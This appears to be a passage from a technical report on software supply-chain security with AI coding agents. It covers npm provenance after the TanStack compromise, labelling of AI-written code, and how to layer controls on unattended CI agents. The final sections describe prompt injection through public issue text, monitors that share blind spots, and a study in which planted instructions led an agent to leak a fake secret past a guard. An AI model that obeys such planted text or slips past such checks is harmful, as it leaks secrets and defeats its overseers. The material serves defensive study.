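SLSA also doesn't present Level 3 as a complete solution. Outside code first got in because one of TanStack's workflows was misconfigured, and the build levels don't assess workflow configuration. An isolated platform would also build malicious code that had reached the main branch. SLSA addresses that problem with a separate Source Track, which records whether a commit went through the required review and who was involved. A team can refuse packages that lack this record, although it can't show how carefully anyone read the change.

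The TanStack attack wasn't unique. In August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised package with valid provenance from trusted publishing. Attackers evidently know that they can use a project's own release process to sign their packages.

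### What the attestations were still good for

The attestations on the TanStack packages correctly named the repository, workflow and branch. These details pointed to TanStack's own release process rather than an impostor's repository or an upload from a maintainer's laptop. Investigators could then see that both runs that published the packages had failed.

That mismatch is useful because a failed release run shouldn't publish anything. SLSA points out that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for checking provenance don't look at whether the run succeeded. Such an alert takes little effort and is worth having, though it wouldn't catch an attack whose malware leaves the tests working.

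The attestations were also more reliable than the author names in the project's Git history. GitHub supplied the repository and workflow recorded in the attestations, but anyone can type any author name into an ordinary Git commit. The attacker had made the malicious commit under the name "claude", with an invented email address, although Anthropic's model was not involved.

An independent rebuild gives stronger evidence than an attestation from the original build. Another organization builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares its file with the original. If the original build added something that isn't in the source, the two files differ. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file, and many projects' builds aren't reproducible.

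Missing provenance can also be informative. GitHub notes that when a package stops using trusted publishing, community members check whether an attacker published the new version with stolen credentials. The pnpm check that would have blocked a malicious axios version uses the same idea.

Provenance is much better at exposing an attacker who bypasses a project's release process than one who compromises it. Attackers steal accounts and tokens often enough that this is still a good reason to use provenance.

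### The October flaw in npm's trusted publishing

Trusted publishing depends on npm correctly identifying the repository to trust. In October 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, fixed a flaw in how npm did this.

The company Bloom Security found a flaw in how npm identified GitHub repositories that maintainers had registered as trusted publishers. Until a registered repository had published a version of the package, npm identified it by its name, which can change, instead of its permanent number. If the maintainers gave up the name before then, someone else could take it and might inherit the right to publish the package.

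*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages about 7,000 lifetime downloads per package, so most of them were probably obscure, though a popular package can depend on an obscure one. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. This shows that agents do try to install such packages, but it doesn't show that anyone had taken the package over.

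GitHub's changelog entry of 2 October, which The Hacker News quotes, describes the fix. A new registration now expires unless the repository publishes successfully within 48 hours. The first successful release ties the registration to what npm's documentation calls the repository's "immutable identity". npm also stopped accepting releases from another kind of CI job that outsiders might be able to trigger.

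Bloom had reported the flaw on 6 June, so the fix took almost four months. GitHub already knew about the general problem, which is that someone who takes over an old name could gain access to cloud services that still trust it. In April, it had begun adding permanent numbers to the standard identity field in new repositories' tokens to prevent this (GitHub, 2026).

This flaw was in the permission to publish, not in the signatures, but a release published this way could presumably still have had valid provenance from a repository with exactly the expected name. To catch this, a checker would also need to compare the repository's permanent ID number.

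### Should a person approve each release?

TanStack complained in its postmortem that trusted publishing includes no review of individual releases. Once maintainers register a workflow, any code that runs in it can get permission to publish. A team that uses a coding agent in CI should therefore keep it out of the release workflow. The agent can prepare a change in a separate workflow, and the release workflow can start after a person merges the change.

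npm also offers staged publishing, in which a CI job submits a version and a maintainer approves it with two-factor login before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that can submit versions but can't publish them. These tokens still need protection, because they can change which existing version people get by default. npm plans to stop automated tokens that skip two-factor login from publishing directly in January 2027.

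An approval step like this might well have stopped the TanStack attack, since a maintainer would have had to approve 84 unexpected versions from two failed runs. Approval fatigue is a smaller problem here than in a coding session, because most projects release far less often than an agent runs commands. But a single malicious version that arrives at the same time as a planned release would be much easier to miss.

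Experts disagree about whether releases should come from CI. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, ranks publishing from a maintainer's own machine with strong two-factor login as the most secure option, because it has fewer hidden parts than CI. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Hex Workload Identity is available!* (2026) instead recommends CI for publishing to Hex, the registry for the Erlang and Elixir languages, now that Hex accepts short-lived identities. Until November 2026, the advice for Hex was not to publish from CI.

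Publishing with a maintainer's login failed in the 2026 axios attack on npm, and publishing from CI failed in the TanStack attack the same year. TanStack also had seven maintainers with publishing rights, and an attacker could have tried to steal credentials from any of them. Building in CI and then requiring a maintainer's approval seems better than either method alone, because an attacker would have to compromise both the build and a maintainer's login.

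GitHub has made some of the underlying mistakes harder to make. Since June, according to GitHub (2026), the standard tool that CI jobs use to fetch code has refused common setups that would run outsiders' unreviewed code with a trusted job's rights. Ose and Steindler (2026) describe this and GitHub's other recent changes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of these changes alter defaults instead of adding options. Changing defaults should help, since TanStack had never audited the workflows in question even though the danger was well known.

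The debate in InfoQ's headline is between waiting periods and signatures. On the evidence from 2026, a project that can have only one should choose the waiting period. A short wait would probably have kept out both the malicious axios and TanStack releases, while a valid signature wouldn't have distinguished TanStack's malicious versions from its real ones. But a waiting period works only if someone detects the attack in that time, and provenance can help with detection.

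### Who publishes provenance, and who checks it?

Most large registries now support trusted publishing, including npm, PyPI, NuGet (.NET), RubyGems, and Crates (Rust). But at the end of November 2026, Swift's package manager still supported only long-lived registry credentials, according to *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026), which proposes to change that.

Packages don't always use trusted publishing when their registry supports it. Maintainers have to set it up for each package, and even then they may publish another way. The October flaw affected only packages whose registered repository had never published a version to npm, so Bloom's count implies that more than 1,500 packages had a trusted publisher they had never used.

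Checking provenance is probably much rarer than publishing it. In npm, the check is a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which a developer or a CI job has to run. npm doesn't appear to publish how many installs are checked this way. A check that looks only for a valid signature also doesn't show whether the package came from the expected repository, which matters most. SLSA acknowledges that few organizations can verify every attestation for all their dependencies. It suggests that a trusted verifier could do the work once and publish a signed summary for others to check.

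Coding agents make manual checks even less realistic. Bloom found that agents can install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. This figure comes from a company that sells protection against such installs, but even a tenth of that would be too many for a person to check one by one.

The check therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't skip it. GitHub (2026) released a preview of one such tool, a package firewall, for its enterprise customers in October. It sits between coding agents or CI machines and the public registries, and administrators set its rules. It can enforce a waiting period, look for known malware, and detect attestation downgrades, where a new version has weaker provenance than earlier ones.

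For the charting library, such a firewall could block a new version that lacks the provenance of earlier ones, and the agent would normally install an older version instead. If the library has never had provenance, the firewall has nothing to compare the new version with. The team could require provenance for every package, but that would also block legitimate libraries whose maintainers haven't set it up. For now, most teams should look more closely at a new package that lacks provenance, and block an update that suddenly loses it until someone has explained why.

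## Can bills of materials and labels show which code an AI wrote?

A software bill of materials can't normally show which code an AI wrote, because it lists the packages in a product rather than who or what wrote each line. Labels can show it, but developers often leave them out, and the labels are easily lost when someone combines or copies code. For much of 2026, the Linux kernel project asked for a label on AI-assisted changes, but only about 10% of the changes in one release cycle had one.

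Build provenance traces a package back to a commit. Finding out whether a person or a model wrote the code in that commit requires a separate record, made as the code is written.

### What an SBOM lists

A program usually generates an SBOM from the lockfile, the installed files or the build. In the SBOM of the developer's web application, the entry for the invented charting library might look like this:

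```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "example-charts",
  "version": "3.2.2",
  "purl": "pkg:npm/example-charts@3.2.2",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4f1c…" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }]
}
```

The `purl` line gives the registry, name and version in a standard form that other programs can look up. A separate part of the file records which components depend on which. If someone finds a flaw in example-charts 3.2.2, a company with an SBOM for each of its products can search all the SBOMs for that version.

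The entry is written in CycloneDX, a format from the security nonprofit OWASP. The other main format, SPDX, comes from the Linux Foundation and began as a way to track software licences. Both can hold all the information above.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, sets out what every SBOM should contain. The new edition's additions include hashes, licences and the name of the tool that generated the SBOM. The "SBOM Author" field names the organization that generated the SBOM, not the author of the code, while "Component Producer" names the organization that created the component. A company whose agents wrote an entire component would still put its own name in both fields.

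### Components, models and lines of code

People often confuse three kinds of record, partly because "AI bill of materials" sounds as if it could mean any of them:

| Record | Example from the charting task | Can SPDX and CycloneDX express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the product | example-charts 3.2.2 | Yes |
| Models and datasets in the product | None, because the chart page doesn't use a model | Yes, since CycloneDX 1.5 (2023) and SPDX 3.0 (2024) |
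| Lines that a model wrote | Lines 40–59 of the chart page | Only with a workaround |

Whether an application contains an AI model doesn't show whether AI wrote its code. An agent can write an entire application that contains no model, and people can program a chatbot by hand. CISA and its G7 partners published separate guidance on SBOMs for AI in May 2026, but it covers AI systems as products, so it wouldn't help anyone find the agent's lines in the charting application.

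SPDX can describe a range of lines in a file as a "snippet" with its own origin, and CycloneDX lets tools add custom properties. A team could use either as a workaround to mark AI-written code, but other companies' tools couldn't interpret the marks without a shared convention.

SBOMs can be unreliable even at their main job, listing a program's components. *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced inconsistent lists, and all four left out dependencies. They have probably improved since, but a missing entry is still weak evidence that a component is absent. CISA now wants SBOMs to mark unknown information explicitly, which would make some of the gaps visible.

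Coding agents may add to the problem. An agent that can't install a library might write a close copy of the function it needs, and a tool that reads package lists won't detect the copy. If the original function has a security flaw, the copy may have it too, and searching the SBOMs won't reveal the flaw.

### Four ways to mark AI-written code

The most common mark is a commit trailer, a line at the end of a commit message. GitHub displays people or tools named in a `Co-authored-by` trailer as co-authors of the commit. The Linux kernel used its own trailer, `Assisted-by`. Its documentation gave the example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, which names an agent, a model version and two code analysis tools.

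A trailer is only text, so anyone can add, change or delete it. It can be false, as the name "claude" was on the TanStack attacker's commit. A trailer also covers a whole commit, even if the model wrote three lines and a person wrote the other 300.

A separate account for an AI agent is harder to fake than a label in a commit message. When GitHub's Copilot cloud agent pushes a branch, GitHub can identify the account without relying on the commit message. But an agent on a developer's machine usually works under the developer's own login. A developer can also copy the cloud agent's code into their own commit.

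Line-level records are more precise. Git's `git blame` command shows which commit last changed a line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that this doesn't reveal whether a human, an AI or both made the change. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, was assessing Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed standard that the code editor's maker published in January as a draft for comment. The draft defines a common format for tools to record which model produced a file or a range of lines, along with the related conversation, but doesn't specify where to store the records.

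One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps its records in the developer's home folder and can share them through Git notes, which are comments attached to a commit without changing it. Another tool, *git ai*, also uses notes. Git doesn't send or download notes by default, so a colleague who clones the repository in the ordinary way won't get them.

A tool can also sign its records. According to *agentdiff 0.1.30*, the documentation of an open-source tool that connects to most major coding agents, each signed record gives the agent, the model, the exact line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt. As with build provenance, the signature doesn't prove that the record is true. If the signing key is on the developer's machine, other programs there may be able to use it to sign a false record.

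| Mark | Who makes the claim | Can someone remove it? | After editing | After squashing | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | The agent or the developer | Yes, by editing the message | Stays on the old commit | Survives if someone keeps it in the new message | Lost |
| Separate agent account | The hosting service | Not easily, but a developer can resubmit the code as their own | Stays on the old commit | Usually survives on the pull request | Lost |
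| Line-level record | A tool connected to the agent | Yes, or the developer can simply not share it | Depends on how well the tool follows changes | Often detached from the code | Normally lost |
| Signed record | Whoever controls the signing key | Yes, but nobody can alter it undetected | Describes the code before the edit | Valid, but may refer to an old commit | Normally lost |

Squashing means combining several commits into one, which many teams do when they merge a pull request.

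All four marks depend on a person or tool detecting that a model was involved. If a developer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser and pastes it into a file, none of these tools is likely to record that a model wrote it. The absence of a mark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

### One function from draft to release

Suppose the agent in the charting task writes a 20-line function that groups sales by month. The team has turned on trailers and a line-level tool. The record then changes roughly like this:

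1. **The agent's draft.** The session log contains the whole function. The line-level tool marks lines 40–59 as the model's work, and the commit has a trailer. This is the most complete the record will ever be.
2. **The developer's edit.** The developer fixes a time-zone error by rewriting eight of the lines, then commits the result. `git blame` now credits the developer with eight lines and the agent's commit with twelve. The line-level tool has to decide what to call a line in which the developer changed one word.
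3. **The squash.** GitHub combines the two commits into a new one with a new ID. If the trailer makes it into the new message, it now covers the developer's fix as well as the agent's draft. A Git note stays attached to the old commit, which is no longer part of the main branch.
4. **A copy.** A colleague pastes the function into another application. Git credits the colleague with all 20 lines.
5. **The release.** The CI job compresses the application's code into one file. Its SBOM lists example-charts but not the function. Build provenance leads back to the squashed commit, where the trailer may be the only remaining sign of the agent.

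Squashing commits does the most avoidable damage. According to a comment in the source code of *agentdiff 0.1.25*, its records survive squashing because each has an ID that doesn't depend on the commit, but the tool still has to work out which lines of the new commit each record describes. A simpler precaution is to keep the original trailers when squashing and to note what the agent did in the pull request, which stays on GitHub after the merge.

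The copy is much harder to deal with, because the colleague may not know that an agent wrote the function and would have no reason to check.

### How much AI-assisted code carries a label?

The best available numbers come from the Linux kernel, which is unusual in having asked for labels and in having public records of every change. These numbers don't give a labelling rate, because nobody knows how many changes involved AI.

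Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, reported in a July mailing-list message that 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, had an `Assisted-by` trailer. For version 7.3, the news site LWN counted 1,884 labelled changes out of 18,533, about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The increase could mean that more people used AI, that more people admitted it, or both.

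Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the 10% of changes that were labelled, because it counts people rather than changes. Someone who uses a model for one patch in ten would count as a user. But even if AI helped with only half of the changes, four in five of those would have had no label.

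Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linux Stans mentions fear of a backlash as one reason for not disclosing AI use. At least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting patches, so the count also misses some people who complied.

These gaps can distort research results. Suppose AI assistance doubled the rate of serious bugs, and half of the unlabelled changes had also involved AI. A comparison of labelled and unlabelled changes would show an increase of only a third, because the supposedly human group would include so many AI-assisted changes. People who follow a labelling rule may also be more careful. The same problem affects GitGuardian's comparison of secret leaks.

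### Can a detector find the unlabelled code?

A reliable detector of AI-written code would make labels much less important. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2025) that existing detectors performed poorly and didn't generalize well enough for practical use. They then built better ones, the best of which had an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100. F1 combines how much of the AI-written code a detector finds with how often its flags are correct.

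A detector with that score could still be of little use on a real project. If half of the test samples were AI-written, a detector could get about this score by finding 80% of the AI-written code and wrongly flagging 14% of the human code. In a project with 1,000 functions, 100 of them written by an AI, the same detector would flag 80 of the AI's functions and 126 written by people, so most of its flags would be wrong.

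The study is also old for this field, and a detector trained on 2024 code may do worse on code from today's models. Mixed authorship is a more lasting problem. The function in the charting example has twelve lines from a model and eight from a person, so labeling it either "human" or "AI" would be incorrect.

Detectors can help researchers estimate how much code in a large collection is AI-written, because researchers can measure the error rate and correct for it. But detectors are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular developer broke a disclosure rule.

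### What current rules require

The kernel's policy has changed twice since July. The original rule was that contributors should name the model. In July, Corbet circulated a patch by fellow developer Christian Brauner that shortened the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM`, on the grounds that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. A September copy of the policy has the shorter form.

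On 8 October, about 30 senior developers at the annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the trailer. The current policy, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions it, but the rules on responsibility remain. Only a human can add the `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it.

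*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to be open about where their content came from, and suggests saying which tools they used and which portions those tools affected. It exempts small jobs such as fixing spelling or completing a variable name. Linuxiac reported in October that the proposal to drop the trailer would leave these guidelines unchanged.

The information now goes in a different place. According to an LWN passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the summit suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but a cover letter doesn't normally become part of the commit, so someone investigating a bug three years later will have to find the email in the mailing-list archive.

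The US guidance on SBOMs doesn't require labels for AI-written code, and its minimum elements don't include any. CISA says the minimum elements "do not create new requirements". They describe what organizations should generate and request from their suppliers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU, to draw up an SBOM as part of their technical documentation. The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, so the charting application's SBOM would have to list example-charts but not necessarily the packages that example-charts brings in. The act doesn't require manufacturers to publish the SBOM or to say which code an AI wrote. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the dates in the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited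 vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the SBOM requirement applies from 11 December 2027.

### Are labels worth having?

Corbet recalls two original reasons for the kernel's label. It would let the project find commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether the label would ever prove useful for either purpose.

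Both reasons depend on knowing which model wrote the code. Once the label contained only `LLM`, it served neither purpose, and the project had less reason to keep asking for it. The 10% rate also meant that any such search would probably have missed most of the affected commits. Searching the code for a security flaw directly is usually better, because it also finds cases where a person made the same mistake. Labels would help most with flaws that are hard to search for.

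LPAR makes a broader legal argument. The US Copyright Office expects people who register a work to disclose which parts are AI-generated. LPAR argues that if nobody can identify those parts of Linux, nobody will be able to enforce Linux's open-source licence in the US. This seems to go too far, because people wrote most of the kernel before language models existed, and they don't lose their copyright when someone later adds unlabelled code. LPAR also acknowledges that the law is unsettled. Still, labels could make it easier to show what a human wrote in a dispute over recent code.

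Labels are of more immediate use in review. In a July exchange with kernel developer Jeff Layton, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted the label because it would affect how to review a patch, and said it was already useful for many patches. By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing it. Hildenbrand (2026), another maintainer, found that it helped only a little. The label didn't show how a contributor had used a model, and when it was missing, reviewers couldn't tell whether the contributor had used one at all.

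Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested addressing the second half of that complaint by teaching the agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. A reviewer who sees that a model wrote both the code and its tests has good reason to check the tests more closely, since the same misunderstanding may be in both.

Layton (2026) proposed in July to remove the requirement because many people didn't follow it, it advertised AI companies, and nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, raised a more fundamental objection in October. He expects contributors to understand what they submit and doesn't think the choice of tool shows whether they do. When a developer argued for another way to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically suggested giving up compilers too.

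Torvalds is right that who or what wrote a piece of code is little guide to whether it is safe, since people also submit security holes and models can fix them. The comparison with compilers is less convincing. A compiler follows fixed rules, while a language model may misunderstand the request, so a reviewer could reasonably want to know that a model was used. But whether the contributor has tested the code matters more, and the kernel's current policy has useful rules on this. An AI preparing a bug report must try to build a test that demonstrates the bug, write a fix and check that the fix works. It must also state anything it couldn't test, and it may never send the report itself.

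Honest labelling can also put contributors at a disadvantage, because the kernel's guidelines allow maintainers to reject tool-generated work outright or review it later than human work. That may be fair to maintainers who receive too many careless patches, but it rewards contributors who don't disclose their tools. At the summit, Torvalds worried that many contributors were ashamed to admit using AI. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by` label instead, and another developer said such a label would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

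A company has a better chance of making labels work than an open project with thousands of volunteers, because it can have the harness add them automatically, keep them through each merge, and make clear that nobody will be penalised for them. It should record the model version so that it can later search for one model's mistakes. Prompts and transcripts need more care, since they can contain passwords or customers' data. The team version of git ai removes secrets from transcripts and restricts who can read them.

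Even then, the company shouldn't use labels to decide which code gets a security review. An attacker can leave a label out or add a false one, and an honest developer may not know that a pasted function came from a model.

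## How are controls combined when no person is watching?

The main method is to let the agent only read and propose actions, while a separate job checks the proposals and has permission to carry them out. Extra checks help less when they fail for the same reasons. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of AI reviewers. In one pair, each reviewer missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed 5.2%, nearly five times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

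### Strangers' text next to secrets

An unattended agent in CI starts on a schedule or when something happens in the repository. It might sort new issues (bug reports and requests posted on the project's page), review pull requests, or check for outdated documentation every night. On a public project, strangers can write issues and comments, which could contain prompt injections, and nobody is watching to notice if the agent abandons its task.

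The danger of running an agent in a CI job depends on what else is in the job. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in a GitHub CI job shares one trust domain by default, so an agent there can read the job's credentials and contact any site. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* notes that these jobs often hold long-lived credentials for cloud services and package registries. A shared trust domain suits ordinary builds, where the team has written every step in advance.

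Unsafe setups are fairly common. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a scan of 13,392 agent workflows in 10,792 repositories. The scanning tool reported 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them as exploitable under their assumptions, or about one for every 27 workflows. Some flaws let outsiders' text into the agent's prompt, and others let outsiders influence a later script through the agent's output. The count doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers had used, and the tool may have missed others.

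By default, Anthropic's setup for Claude Code limits who can start the agent. This helps, but an agent started by a trusted colleague can still read a stranger's comment.

### GitHub's separation of proposing from writing

The separation is older than today's coding agents. The repair bot Repairnator watched for failed CI runs, wrote patches and submitted them as pull requests for people to review, according to *From Assistance to Agency* (2026).

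GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the same idea to Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other agents. GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

Suppose a colleague opens an issue saying that the chart page leaves out December, and the team has a workflow that investigates such reports and proposes fixes. Under the default design in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it would go roughly like this:

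1. A first job checks that the person who triggered the workflow has the required role. It also cleans the issue text, for example by removing links to sites that aren't on the workflow's list.
2. The agent starts in a container with read-only access to the repository. Its network requests go through a firewall that allows only listed sites, and a credential broker holds the key for the model service.
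3. The agent fixes the code in its own copy and requests a pull request. The system saves the request and the patch as files, and nothing changes on GitHub yet.
4. When the agent has finished, a detection job examines those files. It uses a model instructed to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, and it has no write access.
5. If the files pass, another job opens the pull request. Only this job can write to the repository, and it carries out only the kinds of change that the team has declared.
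6. A developer reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

By default, the agent can open one pull request per run. The pull request opens as a draft, and the agent can't change that. Opening the pull request doesn't start the project's CI jobs unless the team has set that up.

If the detection job breaks down, the workflow stops without writing anything, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. A team can require a person's approval before the writing job starts. GitHub's servers enforce that approval outside the workflow, so the agent can't influence it. By default, GitHub also ends each run once it has used $10 worth of AI credits, because nobody is there to stop an agent stuck in a loop.

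### The same fix in one job

Now suppose the team had put the agent in a single ordinary CI job. The job can write to the code, issues and pull requests, has unrestricted network access, and holds a token for publishing the application. A misdirected agent could do far more:

| What the agent might do | One job with full rights | Separate jobs, GitHub's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code | On any branch the team hasn't protected | Only by proposing one draft pull request |
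| Change the package list or the agent's own instructions | Yes, like other files | The writing job refuses |
| Publish a new version | Yes, with the stored token | No, because the agent has no token |
| Leak secrets | Any secret in the job, to any site | The agent gets no repository secrets, and the firewall limits where it can send data |
| Flood the project with issues | Yes | Only if the team allows issues, and then up to a set number |
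| Write a fix with a security hole | Yes, and perhaps merge it too | Yes, but the detection job and a developer can catch it |

The last row is the main remaining weakness. Separate jobs prevent the agent from acting on a bad fix, but the fix can still look reasonable to everyone who checks it.

The defaults can also block legitimate work. Adding the charting library means changing `package.json`, and the writing job rejects patches that touch package lists, agent instructions or anything in the `.github` folder, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. The team can instead have the job push the branch and open an issue so that a person can review the change before creating the pull request. That suits this task because a person should approve new dependencies anyway. Another setting permits changes to all protected files, but it removes much more protection than adding one library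 requires.

Other defaults have to be turned off for the riskiest jobs. On public repositories, the system filters out content unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it, according to GitHub's FAQ. The filter would have hidden any comment by a stranger on the December issue from the agent. But an agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read them, so GitHub tells teams to turn the filter off for that work, where strangers' text is most common. Such an agent should have very few ways to act, perhaps only the right to request a label.

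According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, pull requests from forks also don't start these workflows by default. Forks are separate copies of a repository that outsiders often use to propose changes, so a team that wants an agent to review outside contributions has to allow pull requests from forks to start the workflows.

### Why two controls may not multiply

The share of harmful actions that get past two controls depends on how often the second control misses the actions that the first one missed. People often justify layering controls by multiplying their overall miss rates, so that two controls that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together let through only 1%. That calculation is correct only if the two controls fail independently.

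The following numbers are illustrative. Each control on its own misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions:

| Why the two controls miss actions | Actions that get through both |
|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 10 |
| Half of each control's misses have a shared cause | About 53 |
| All misses have the same cause | 100 |

In the middle case, the shared cause lets 50 actions past both controls, and about three more get past both by chance. In the last case, the second control stops no additional actions, although it would still stop 90% if tested alone.

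*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang, who isn't one of the authors of the earlier study of vague requests, tried to find out. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked, a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and four AI judges:

| Pair | Each alone misses | Expected if independent | Both missed |
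|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In each of the six possible pairs, the two judges tended to miss the same actions, including when the models came from different companies. The judges may share a weakness, or some actions may be hard for any model to recognise. Yang couldn't separate the two explanations.

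Improving one layer didn't always improve the combined system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20%, but combinations of three judges already caught everything the new rules caught. A team choosing between two additional checks should therefore test them on what its current checks miss.

The table counts a request for human review as a successful catch. When nobody is available to review, that is true only if the pipeline stops and waits. If requests for review are counted as misses, adding the rules to each of the four possible groups of three judges caught a total of 86 actions the groups had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. If they are counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21.

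The rules probably look better here than they would elsewhere, because their developers had tuned them on some of the same actions. On an outside set, the rules alone missed 52.9%, and adding a judge helped, but less than it would have if their errors were independent. No attacker adapted to the controls, and someone who knew the rules could write actions that avoid them, so the 1.3% doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

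### Shared causes in real pipelines

By default, GitHub's detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the same text might mislead both. Teams can choose another engine for the job or add a different kind of check, such as a program that searches the patch for known secret formats. Yang's results suggest that adding a different kind of check would help more than changing the engine.

The same list of allowed sites also determines where the firewall lets the agent connect and which links the cleaning step keeps, so an overly broad entry weakens both protections. GitHub warns that its higher layers may fail if an attacker gets through the bottom one, which includes the kernel, the container software and the firewall. Such a breach could defeat several protections in the table above.

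Controls can also fail together if the agent can edit their settings. A single change to a project's configuration could loosen the agent's permissions and switch off the test that would have caught the resulting problem. The agent should therefore be unable to change the rules it works under or the checks on its output. GitHub follows this principle by refusing changes to protected files, and a team with its own pipeline can keep such settings in a repository that the agent can't write to.

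Caches can connect jobs that look separate. A CI cache stores downloaded packages and build results so that later jobs run faster. If a job that handles outsiders' pull requests can write to a cache that the release job reads, the release job relies on files from a less trusted job, whatever permissions each job has. GitHub's FAQ advises against sharing writable caches between trusted and less trusted jobs. The TanStack compromise showed how much damage outside code can do once it influences a release build. A release job takes longer if it downloads everything afresh, but most projects release rarely enough to accept the delay.

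The hardest dependency to remove is a trusted program that acts on the agent's output, because the agent is useless if nothing acts on that output. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes CI as a form of "privilege amplification" because a sandboxed agent may be able to start a workflow that has production credentials. GitHub's own system can bring this problem back. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a team can let the writing job start other workflows, approve a CI run that is waiting for permission and, as an experimental feature, merge pull requests. Each option removes a point at which a person might have intervened.

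The receiving program should treat the agent's output as untrusted, accept only a narrow set of requests, and check their content as well as their type. GitHub does some of this for its built-in outputs, but custom jobs don't get all the same protections, so a team that writes one has to add its own checks.

### A test of three controls together

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured how a trusted program changes the protection that other controls provide. Their agent was given small repository tasks, some of which included uploading a report to an approved service. They combined a guard that checked each proposed action, a sandbox without network access, and a trusted program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. In the attack versions, the agent read planted instructions, including some to send out a fake secret. The two main rounds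 had 110 and 300 runs.

With the sandbox alone, the attacks caused no observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in the first round and 12 of 24 in the second. Adding the guard and the sending program made the uploads work again but also let secrets out, because the guard checked where a request was going and not what it contained.

A check on the content stopped most of these leaks without blocking ordinary work, but two attacks in the second round still leaked a secret. In a separate test of 12 runs, a much stricter check that accepted only reports in an exact form blocked both attacks, but it also rejected both harmless reports with varied formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks, though the researchers tried it in only four runs.

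These are small tests of one model on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems. The way the controls interacted is more informative. It matches what happened with Claude Cowork, where files left through an approved connection, a problem that a test of the sandbox alone would have missed.

Neither this study nor Yang's tested a complete CI pipeline against attackers who adapt to it. GitHub doesn't appear to have published how often its combined layers stop an attack, or how many harmless proposals they block. A useful study would run the same attacks against the full design and then with each layer switched off in turn, to show which layers add protection and which only duplicate another layer. It would also need to check what reached the repository or the network, because a log entry marked "blocked" doesn't prove that nothing got out by another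 route.

### What official guidance recommends

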